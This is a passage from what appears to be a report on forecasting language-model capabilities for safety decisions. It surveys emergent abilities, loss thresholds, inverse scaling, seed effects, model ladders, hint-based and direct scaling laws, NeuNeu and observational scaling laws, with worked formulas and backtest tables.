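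Even with the right steps, the forecast of accuracy on each step has to be precise. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get each of 30 steps right with probability 0.98, give or take 0.01. By the formula above, the chance of finishing the whole task is then anywhere between 40% and 74%. The independence assumption, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, adds another error. Imagine a model that never fails a step on half of its problems and gets each step right with probability 0.80 on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 0.90, so the formula gives a 4% success rate on 30-step problems, but the model would solve about half of them.

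A dangerous task may also be all-or-nothing in reality. An attacker who completes 29 of 30 necessary steps has not broken in, so the sharp curve may describe the harm better than the smooth one. If failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A developer making an inability argument would therefore need to measure both success per step, which shows how close the model is, and success over many attempts, which shows what an attacker could get from it.

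### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size to look for sudden changes. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

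On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The shared threshold is surprising because the four differ in language and format. Du and colleagues suggest that the common factor is their difficulty.

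They then repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed at chance until the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), and lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores

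(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved but were no better than 0.75. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have the same cause.

Du and colleagues therefore define emergence in terms of loss. With performance scaled so that guessing counts as zero, and with η as the threshold,

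performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. Once someone has found η for a task, a developer can combine it with a scaling law and estimate how much compute it takes to cross. The difficulty is finding η in the first place, because models above the threshold all perform at chance and give no hint of where it is. OpenAI's chief scientist had the same problem with his own loss series, since he could match abilities to loss levels only after the models had reached them.

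A threshold also depends on the text and tokenizer used, so the 2.2 can't be compared with OpenAI's figures. Still, the gradual climb in scores after the threshold is encouraging. A developer that tests checkpoints during a run would see scores rise above chance well before they became high, although it would already have started the run.

### Scores that get worse with scale

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues study in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Wei and colleagues found five such tasks in BIG-Bench, mostly tests of social bias. They also describe TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common human falsehoods.

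The trend can then reverse, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. This could happen, for example, if a small model knows too little about a topic to do more than guess, a medium-sized one has picked up a popular misconception, and a large one has also learned the correction. TruthfulQA partly illustrates this, because the largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version. But Gopher and GPT-3 differ in more than size, so this does not show that scores fall and then rise as models in a single family get larger.

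Wei and colleagues found a clearer reversal with a training technique. Fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions made LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made the 68-billion-parameter model better. A developer that tried the technique only on small models would have rejected it, or left its benefits out of a forecast for a large model. Other researchers soon made a similar method work at 11 billion parameters with a different network design, so the size at which the technique starts to help is not fixed either.

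Scores that fall with scale before rising are more misleading than scores that stay flat at chance. A careful forecaster can tell that flat scores contain no information about larger models. Falling scores suggest that the next model will do even worse, so a developer could mistake them for support for an inability argument. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found regular trends on only 39% of the tasks it examined. It describes both emergence and U-shaped scaling as structural breaks, meaning that the function that fits the small models is different from the one that fits the large models.

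### Chance in the timing

Later research has examined whether when an ability appears depends on chance. Two training runs with the same design, data and budget can differ because developers give the parameters random starting values and shuffle the training text. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated training runs with different seeds, on tasks that require a model to handle longer sequences than it trained on. Most runs did either well or poorly, with few in between. If a researcher trained only one model of each size, performance could appear to improve smoothly or to leap, depending on the seed. A leap appeared when one model did poorly and the next size up did well.

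*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined the training of Pythia, a set of open models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Abilities appeared sharply and at random times, when a model learned the patterns of attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) that the task needs. The paper also found that larger models have a higher chance of success across seeds.

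*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such abilities as inherently unpredictable. The results on seeds are more hopeful. They suggest that an ability can appear suddenly in a single run while the share of runs that acquire it rises with model size. A forecaster could extrapolate that share, but estimating it would take many training runs. If 10% of runs at some size acquire an ability, a developer that trains ten models of that size has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The developer will probably train its largest model only once, so even if it knew the share exactly, it could predict only the probability that this model will have the ability. The largest Pythia model in these experiments had 410 million parameters, and it is unknown whether seeds matter as much in frontier models.

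There is also evidence that some transitions are real changes inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several measures during training, including word length and vocabulary in the model's output, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. Because these measures were continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the change. But a vocabulary shift in a small model is very different from a dangerous ability, and the result does not show that such abilities appear the same way.

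If the internal change comes first, it might serve as a warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component closely matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and it typically gave warning about 15% of the training run in advance.

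Howe then designed an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own, and blocked the models from learning induction. The component formed anyway and gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule that combined several internal signs gave none. Howe is the sole author of this preprint, and he limits his claim to small models and to abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already know. Nobody has a comparable account of the mechanism behind, say, finding flaws in software. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless treat internal precursors and behaviour forecasting as part of the field's work on safety.

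### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes a model solves a known task earlier than expected. The developer has the right test and may have the right curve, but the new model has better data or a better training recipe than the forecast assumed. This apparently happened with PaLM on the 14 BIG-Bench tasks. The sudden drop in OpenAI's losses in 2026 could produce many surprises of this kind. The remedy is to forecast the inputs as ranges that reflect the real uncertainty, and to start work on safeguards earlier than the central estimate would require.

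In other cases, scores on a known task stay flat as models improve, then start to rise. Scores on Word in Context stayed at chance up to the scale of GPT-3, and MMLU scores in Du and colleagues' experiments stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2. Developers can detect some of these rises early by using more test problems, scoring individual steps and running several seeds, and can catch others during the run by testing checkpoints. If every smaller model scores at chance and no finer measure shows improvement, the developer should still assign substantial probability to the higher capability levels, because those scores are poor evidence that the next model will also score at chance.

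None of this helps with an ability that nobody was testing for. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people can give a language model any input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone tries them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything. To show that harmful uses can go unnoticed too, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They consider this use unacceptable, and people did not typically deploy such models for it.

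Capability thresholds offer partial protection because they specify harms in advance, even when nobody knows which skills will lead to them. But a developer that tests only for familiar ways of breaking into computers could miss a model that can do it another way. To guard against this, the developer has to pay people to explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, which they can do only after it has been trained.

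## Predicting task scores from small training runs

A developer that has chosen its tests in advance can try to forecast the next model's scores on them by training a series of small models, scoring each one, and extrapolating. Because it trains all the models itself, it can use the data, network design and training method planned for the large model at every size, so differences in the scores come mostly from scale.

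### From loss to accuracy

Accuracy is hard to extrapolate because it can stay at chance through several model sizes. Most methods therefore predict a loss first and then convert it into a score. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this two-step method in detail. It uses a task loss rather than the loss on general text. The task loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer to each question, and is divided by the answer's length in bytes to reduce the tokenizer's effect.

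In the first step, they predict the task loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the Chinchilla formula with new coefficients for every test. In the second, they turn the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

- L is the task loss.
- b is the score that a model gets by guessing.
- a is the distance between that score and the highest possible one.
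- L₀ is the midpoint, the loss at which a model has covered half of that distance.
- k is the steepness of the curve.

The accuracy curve is flat at both ends because weak models guess and very strong ones get nearly everything right. Small models of different sizes tend to fall on the same curve, even partway through training, so a developer can fit the curve to saved checkpoints as well as finished models. Bhagia and colleagues got about 1,400 points from 16 training runs this way.

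Consider an invented test with four options per question, so that guessing scores 0.25. The midpoint loss is 0.80 and the steepness is 40:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(40(L − 0.80)))

The table shows what happens if the model's true loss is 0.02 lower than the developer predicted.

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 lower | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25.2% | 25.4% | 0.2 points |
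| 0.85 | 33.9% | 42.4% | 8.4 points |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 76.7% | 14.2 points |
| 0.75 | 91.1% | 95.7% | 4.6 points |

An error of 0.02 in the loss moves accuracy by about 14 points at the midpoint, where the slope is −ak/4, or −7.5 in this example. An error of that size is modest, since the two fits of the Chinchilla formula differed by about 0.08 in their loss forecasts for a run with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

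Whether such an error matters depends on how close the forecast is to the developer's threshold. Suppose that a score of 60% would rule out an inability argument, and that the error in the loss forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the predicted loss is 0.80, the model has about a 57% chance of reaching 60%, which hardly helps the developer choose, but at a predicted loss of 0.75 the chance is over 99%.

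The curve may also be wrong. Suppose every small model has a loss of 0.90 or more. At 0.90, the curve above gives 26.3% accuracy, and a curve with its midpoint at 0.75 gives 25.2%. A 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is too large to distinguish them. But at a loss of 0.80, the first curve gives 62.5% and the second gives 33.9%. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to stabilise their fits, but this does little to locate the midpoint.

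### GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo

OpenAI made an early public forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the company fitted a power law to models trained with a thousand times less compute and extrapolated it to predict GPT-4's mean log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This metric is the average, over problems, of the logarithm of the model's success rate.

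Taking the logarithm of a model's success rate makes early progress easier to see. A model that goes from solving a problem 1% of the time to 10% gains only 9 percentage points, but the natural logarithm of its success rate rises from −4.6 to −2.3. Although the overall trend was smooth, OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse as models grew, so a developer that needs to know about one skill can't rely on the average alone.

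Meta used the two-step method in 2024 for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It first predicted the loss on correct answers from training compute, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. According to Bhagia and colleagues, the forecast covered only one test, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. They also say that forecasts like this one needed at least 5% of the target model's compute, plus more to first find the best model size for each compute budget.

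Bhagia and colleagues wanted a method that needed less compute and worked on more tests. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They then forecast the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training data, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train these two models. The larger of the two took about 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder.

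The forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the true score on four of the eight tests: the MMLU exam, HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. Errors were largest on ARC-Challenge, at about 17% of the true score. The ladder also gave larger errors when Bhagia and colleagues used it for a model with 32 billion parameters.

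Some of the accurate forecasts may be partly luck. Bhagia and colleagues excluded BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from their eight main tasks because its results were noisy. Their forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on BoolQ was off by 11.4%, and the S-shaped curve was off by 4.3% even when they gave it the true loss. But the final forecast was off by only 1.8%, because the two errors largely cancelled out. A developer that checked only the final score could wrongly conclude that both steps worked.

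Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to know in advance which forecasts to distrust. They measured how much the loss on each test fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, and compared this with the later error of the S-shaped curve. The correlation across ten tests was 0.82, but it depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuations and by far the largest error. Without that test, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.33.

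The choice of loss also affects accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the ordinary loss on web text, the prediction error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller target fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the forecast for MMLU got worse. They could see this only because they had the true scores, whereas a developer has to choose a loss for each test before the training run, without knowing which will work.

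### The problem with wrong answers

All of these OLMo tests are multiple choice. Bhagia and colleagues used a version in which the prompt doesn't list the options. They computed the model's loss on each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. Developers more often list the options and ask for a letter, but models with fewer than several billion parameters can't reliably answer this way, so scores from a ladder of small models provide little basis for extrapolation.

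Rylan Schaeffer, who had argued a year earlier that many sudden jumps come from scoring rules, examined why even simple multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of accuracy from the model's raw output to the final mark:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log probability.
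2. The researcher converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. The researcher divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, because the model also gives some probability to text that is not on the list.
4. If the correct answer has the highest probability among the options, the model gets the question right.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the result of each scoring step followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did after the third step, which divides the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed answers. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further.

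The correlation weakens when the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. A forecaster who predicted only the 0.4 would not know whether the model gets the question right.

The probability of the wrong answers also tends to rise with compute. A larger model is presumably better at predicting what an answer to a science question looks like, which makes every plausible option more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models giving the same probability to the correct answer could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to wrong ones. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure, did not solve the problem, because it also depends on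 the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that these fluctuations don't simply average out over many questions. A small shift in probability between two wrong answers can change accuracy only if one of them was close in probability to the correct answer. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation has limits, since Bhagia and colleagues predicted four overall scores for OLMo to within 2 points without modelling individual questions.

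### Detecting an ability early

None of these methods works well if every small model scores zero. In that case, forecasters have three ways to measure small differences between weak models.

The simplest way to measure progress on tasks that small models almost always fail is to let the model try many times. In 2023, Shengding Hu and colleagues sampled answers to each problem until the model succeeded. If three successive models needed about 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 attempts, a forecaster would see a clear trend, even though all three would score near zero on the ordinary test.

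This requires a quick automatic check of each answer and gets expensive for long tasks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost at least $30 million. Small models are cheaper to run, but they would need more attempts.

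Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data from the task. They fitted a law describing the effect of the amount of data, which they could use to forecast performance on the original test. This suits safety work in one respect, because testers who make an inability argument already train the model on their proxy tasks. To forecast a dangerous skill, however, the developer would need examples of it to train on.

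Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a third approach, giving the model hints. In one version, they show it the first part of a worked solution, and in another the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They can also blend its choice of each token with that of a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. They then fit a single curve to the results at every model size and every level of help. In its simplest form, it is

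accuracy = σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is training compute and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The formula treats help as a substitute for compute. For example, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, showing half of the solution (H = 0.5) adds 3 inside the brackets, as much as multiplying compute by 10^1.5, or about 32.

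Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, using the mathematical word problems in GSM8K. Without help, models below 10^22 FLOP scored close to zero. With half of the words in the solution hidden, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. They used the teacher and only the models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of a model with a thousand times more compute, and came within 3 points of its true score of 25.9%. The forecast from an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10^22 FLOP.

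They also ran the method on several families of finished models with two harder tests, AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Across all the tests and families, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

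This comparison somewhat favours hints. The main results leave out cases in which every model scored above zero on the ordinary test, where an ordinary curve has the most data. On Delphi, hiding words and showing the start of the solution also gave substantial errors in opposite directions when the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit. Their average did well partly because these errors cancelled out.

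### Skipping the loss

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that going through a loss adds unnecessary error, since mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. They propose predicting accuracy from compute directly:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are coefficients for each test. If α is about 0.30, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. If a model trained with 10^20 FLOP scores 4%, models trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would then score 20%, 45% and 67%. The formula gives an S-shaped curve with two coefficients, whereas the second step of the usual method alone has four.

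Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and scored them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2.0 points in one comparison and 1.5 in another, where their own versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points. A more flexible direct formula fitted the small runs more closely than the simple one but had a larger average error on the big runs, 2.0 points. A close fit to small runs is therefore poor evidence that a formula will extrapolate well.

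Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy in a single step from model size and data. The two results are hard to compare because the formulas differ and the OLMo forecasts extrapolated much further. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when they fitted their formula. This removes noisy results, but the method can't be used to predict scores on a task until some of the small models can already do it.

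The paper also reports that the formula is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The formula also depends on the training data, and models trained only on web text scored at chance on code and mathematics. The paper gives average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals, which are ranges that contain the true result as often as claimed. A developer that needs the probability of crossing a threshold would have to estimate those ranges separately.

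In an extension for HumanEval, Krajewski and colleagues modelled the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. This is relevant to misuse because an attacker can often try again. The researchers fitted the model to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts per problem, and its predictions differed from the held-out pass rates by 2.8 points on average.

### How many tasks are predictable

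Lourie and colleagues found regular trends on only 39% of tasks, which seems to contradict these results. They classified 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. On 18 tasks, performance followed a nearly straight line once the researchers had suitably transformed the loss. The other 28 included tasks on which scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues classify "breakthrough" scaling, in which scores stay low and then climb, as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the two-step method assumes this shape. A forecaster with models on the rising part of the curve could still do well on these tasks. The 39% is the share of tasks that follow one simple pattern in one collection of experiments, and the share that some method could forecast may be higher. The study classified the shape of existing curves, so it has no extrapolation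 distance to compare with those of the other studies.

Lourie and colleagues' evidence on changes in the setup is more worrying for developers. They compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA had an irregular curve in one group's results and a clean one in the other's, although the groups shared some training data. One known difference was that the first group offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

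The text used to measure the loss can also matter. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one body of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. A developer that has found a regular curve for a test therefore needs to recheck the curve whenever it changes its data or how it runs the test.

### Forecasting from the start of the run

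Instead of looking for a formula, some of the same researchers then trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's scores will develop (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). NeuNeu receives the scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 pieces of text. An average loss would hide how those probabilities are distributed, and two models with the same average may be good at different things.

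Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested it on other runs, including models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. Across 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves had the advantage of using the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on 13 tasks that were not in its training data.

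However, NeuNeu needs the first 20% of a run to forecast the rest, so the final model uses at most five times the compute already observed. A developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run or to speed up work on safeguards, but not to decide whether to start. Not all of its low errors are impressive, either. On MMLU, NeuNeu missed by 2.0 points, while always guessing the average score from its training data would have missed by only 3.9.

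NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates may be more useful for safety. Its ranges should contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues also used it to predict which of two training runs would finish with the higher score, and it was right 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for S-shaped curves. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from following the scores over time, and only about a tenth came from the detailed text probabilities.

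### The quality of the small runs

Every forecast made before training depends on small experiments, which are harder to run well than they look. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256.

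Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Of the combinations the researchers picked at random, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. If a developer does the same small amount of tuning on every model, the smallest models will therefore tend to fall furthest short of their best loss. The curve then looks steeper than it should, and the developer may expect too much of the large model. Tuning the small models takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if the data grow in proportion to the model.

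Forecasts far beyond the data can be unreliable even after careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. In a two-step forecast, the steep part of the S-shaped curve would magnify these differences.

Repeating runs with different random seeds also helps. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models to average over seeds. With the teacher's help, their forecasts had a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original copy at each budget.

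### Distance and danger

The table compares the main tests by how much more compute the target had than the largest run behind the forecast.

| Method | What the forecaster had seen | Increase in compute | Average error | Task closest to a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo ladder, two steps | 16 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters | About 200 times | 4.2 points on 8 tasks | None: knowledge and common-sense questions |
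| Direct law | Runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2.0 points on 12 tasks | Short programming problems |
| NeuNeu | The first 20% of the same run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points on 66 tasks | None: classification questions |
| Hints with a teacher | Runs with up to 10^20 FLOP | 1,000 times | Under 3 points on one forecast | Mathematical word problems |

The smallest average errors over many tasks come from the shortest extrapolations. The forecast with hints is an exception, but it covers only one model and one test. Even the largest OLMo target, with 32 billion parameters, used only about 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/90 of the compute in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case.

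None of these tasks tests a dangerous capability, and neither do the 46 tasks behind the 39% figure. HumanEval comes closest, since a cyberattacker also has to write code, but its problems are short and a program can check the answers. Breaking into a network takes many steps, with tools and feedback from the target. The direct law's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, which requires several steps of arithmetic. Its error on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 0.5 points. Two tests can't establish a pattern, but longer tasks may well be harder to forecast, because small errors in the predicted success rate of each step compound.

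Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to such tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. They did not try this on safety tests, though they consider doing so especially worthwhile. A developer could use this method to measure how close its small models are to completing an attack that none of them could start. But the developer would need a successful attempt to replay, and for OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, that could mean already having a working zero-day exploit against a hardened system.

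## Predicting task scores from models that already exist

Training a series of small models takes compute and careful tuning, and the resulting curve covers only one developer's recipe. Companies and universities have released hundreds of models and published their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. An observational scaling law is a formula fitted to these published scores instead of to one's own training runs.

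Models from different developers do not lie on one curve. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with roughly the same recipe, such as Meta's Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some families get much more ability out of the same compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) deals with this difficulty by assuming that all models share a few underlying abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

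### From a table of scores to a prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used 77 pretrained models from 21 families, and eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages.
2. Replace the columns with a few factors, using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.
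3. Within each family, fit a straight line between each factor and the logarithm of training compute: S = θ log C + ν. S is the factor score, and θ and ν are different for every family.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the factors to the task of interest: accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ is the same function as in the formula for hints. All the families share this curve.

The first factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within families, the first factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). But several families have only three or four models, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

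The 80% also depends on which models and tests are in the table. The models with known compute ranged from about 10^20 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and scores on almost any two tests will rise together over a range that wide. A single factor would probably explain less of the variation among the few most capable models, which are much closer to each other. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of two public leaderboards, in which one factor explained 85% of the variation, and another analysis of a broader set of tests, in which three factors explained 82%.

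Their published formula for multiplying two-digit numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Because each factor is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the formula can use the scores directly:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 WinoGrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

Here p is the predicted accuracy, and each name stands for the model's score on that benchmark, from 0 to 1. XWinograd tests common sense in several languages. A second formula converts the result into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need for the same accuracy:

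ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.22 log₁₀(C/10^21) − 4.45

The table applies both formulas to three of the models.

| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Predicted accuracy | Llama-2 compute for the same accuracy (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43% | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion parameters | 5.8 × 10^22 | 57% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10^23 | 33% | 4.9 × 10^22 |

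BLOOM used the most compute and has the lowest predicted accuracy. It trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of Chinchilla's ratio, which probably explains part of the gap. Compared with Llama-2's compute, BLOOM's was about an eighth as effective on this task, and the Qwen model's was 2.4 times as effective. A curve relating accuracy to compute alone would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

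### Backtests on emergent and agent tasks

To check the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. For most tasks, the weaker group was the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, and the stronger group was the other 30.

They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classified as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the sudden jumps in scores became smooth S-curves. The factors predicted the stronger models' scores well, even when most of the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from training compute or model size were much worse.

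For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value, because at the usual value many models in the fit already scored close to 100%, which made the forecast trivial. They also removed GSM8K from the table for these tasks, because it involves much the same arithmetic. For the task of writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the forecast predicted the rise in scores but not its exact shape. They suggest this is because none of their benchmarks covers the skill well.

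Agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, are closer to what a safety team needs to predict. Ruan and colleagues tested their method on these tasks using models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and held out the top 10% of models on each of two collections, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The method accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both and Claude 2's score on AgentBench. Programming scores had a large weight in both formulas. But very few models were held out, and when Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the AgentBench models instead, the method somewhat underestimated the strongest ones, which is worse for a safety argument than overestimating them.

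To avoid fitting the method to known results, they also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September on 20 models released in between, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas for emergent tasks predicted the new models' scores well. The formula for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning was somewhat off, though it still predicted scores better than compute did.

### What is missing before training

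All of these backtests used the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks as input. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval. They later clarified that their predictions start from benchmark scores, not from training compute, and they say that the method does not carry over directly to decisions about pretraining. A model that does not exist yet has no benchmark scores, so a developer has to forecast its factors first.

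One way is to extend the line for the model's own family (the third step above). The developer still has to train several smaller models with the new recipe, although it can use other developers' models to fit the S-curve. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasting a task from compute within a single family typically takes at least five models, and even then the results were erratic. In each of the two families they tried, the extrapolation was accurate on one task and poor on the other.

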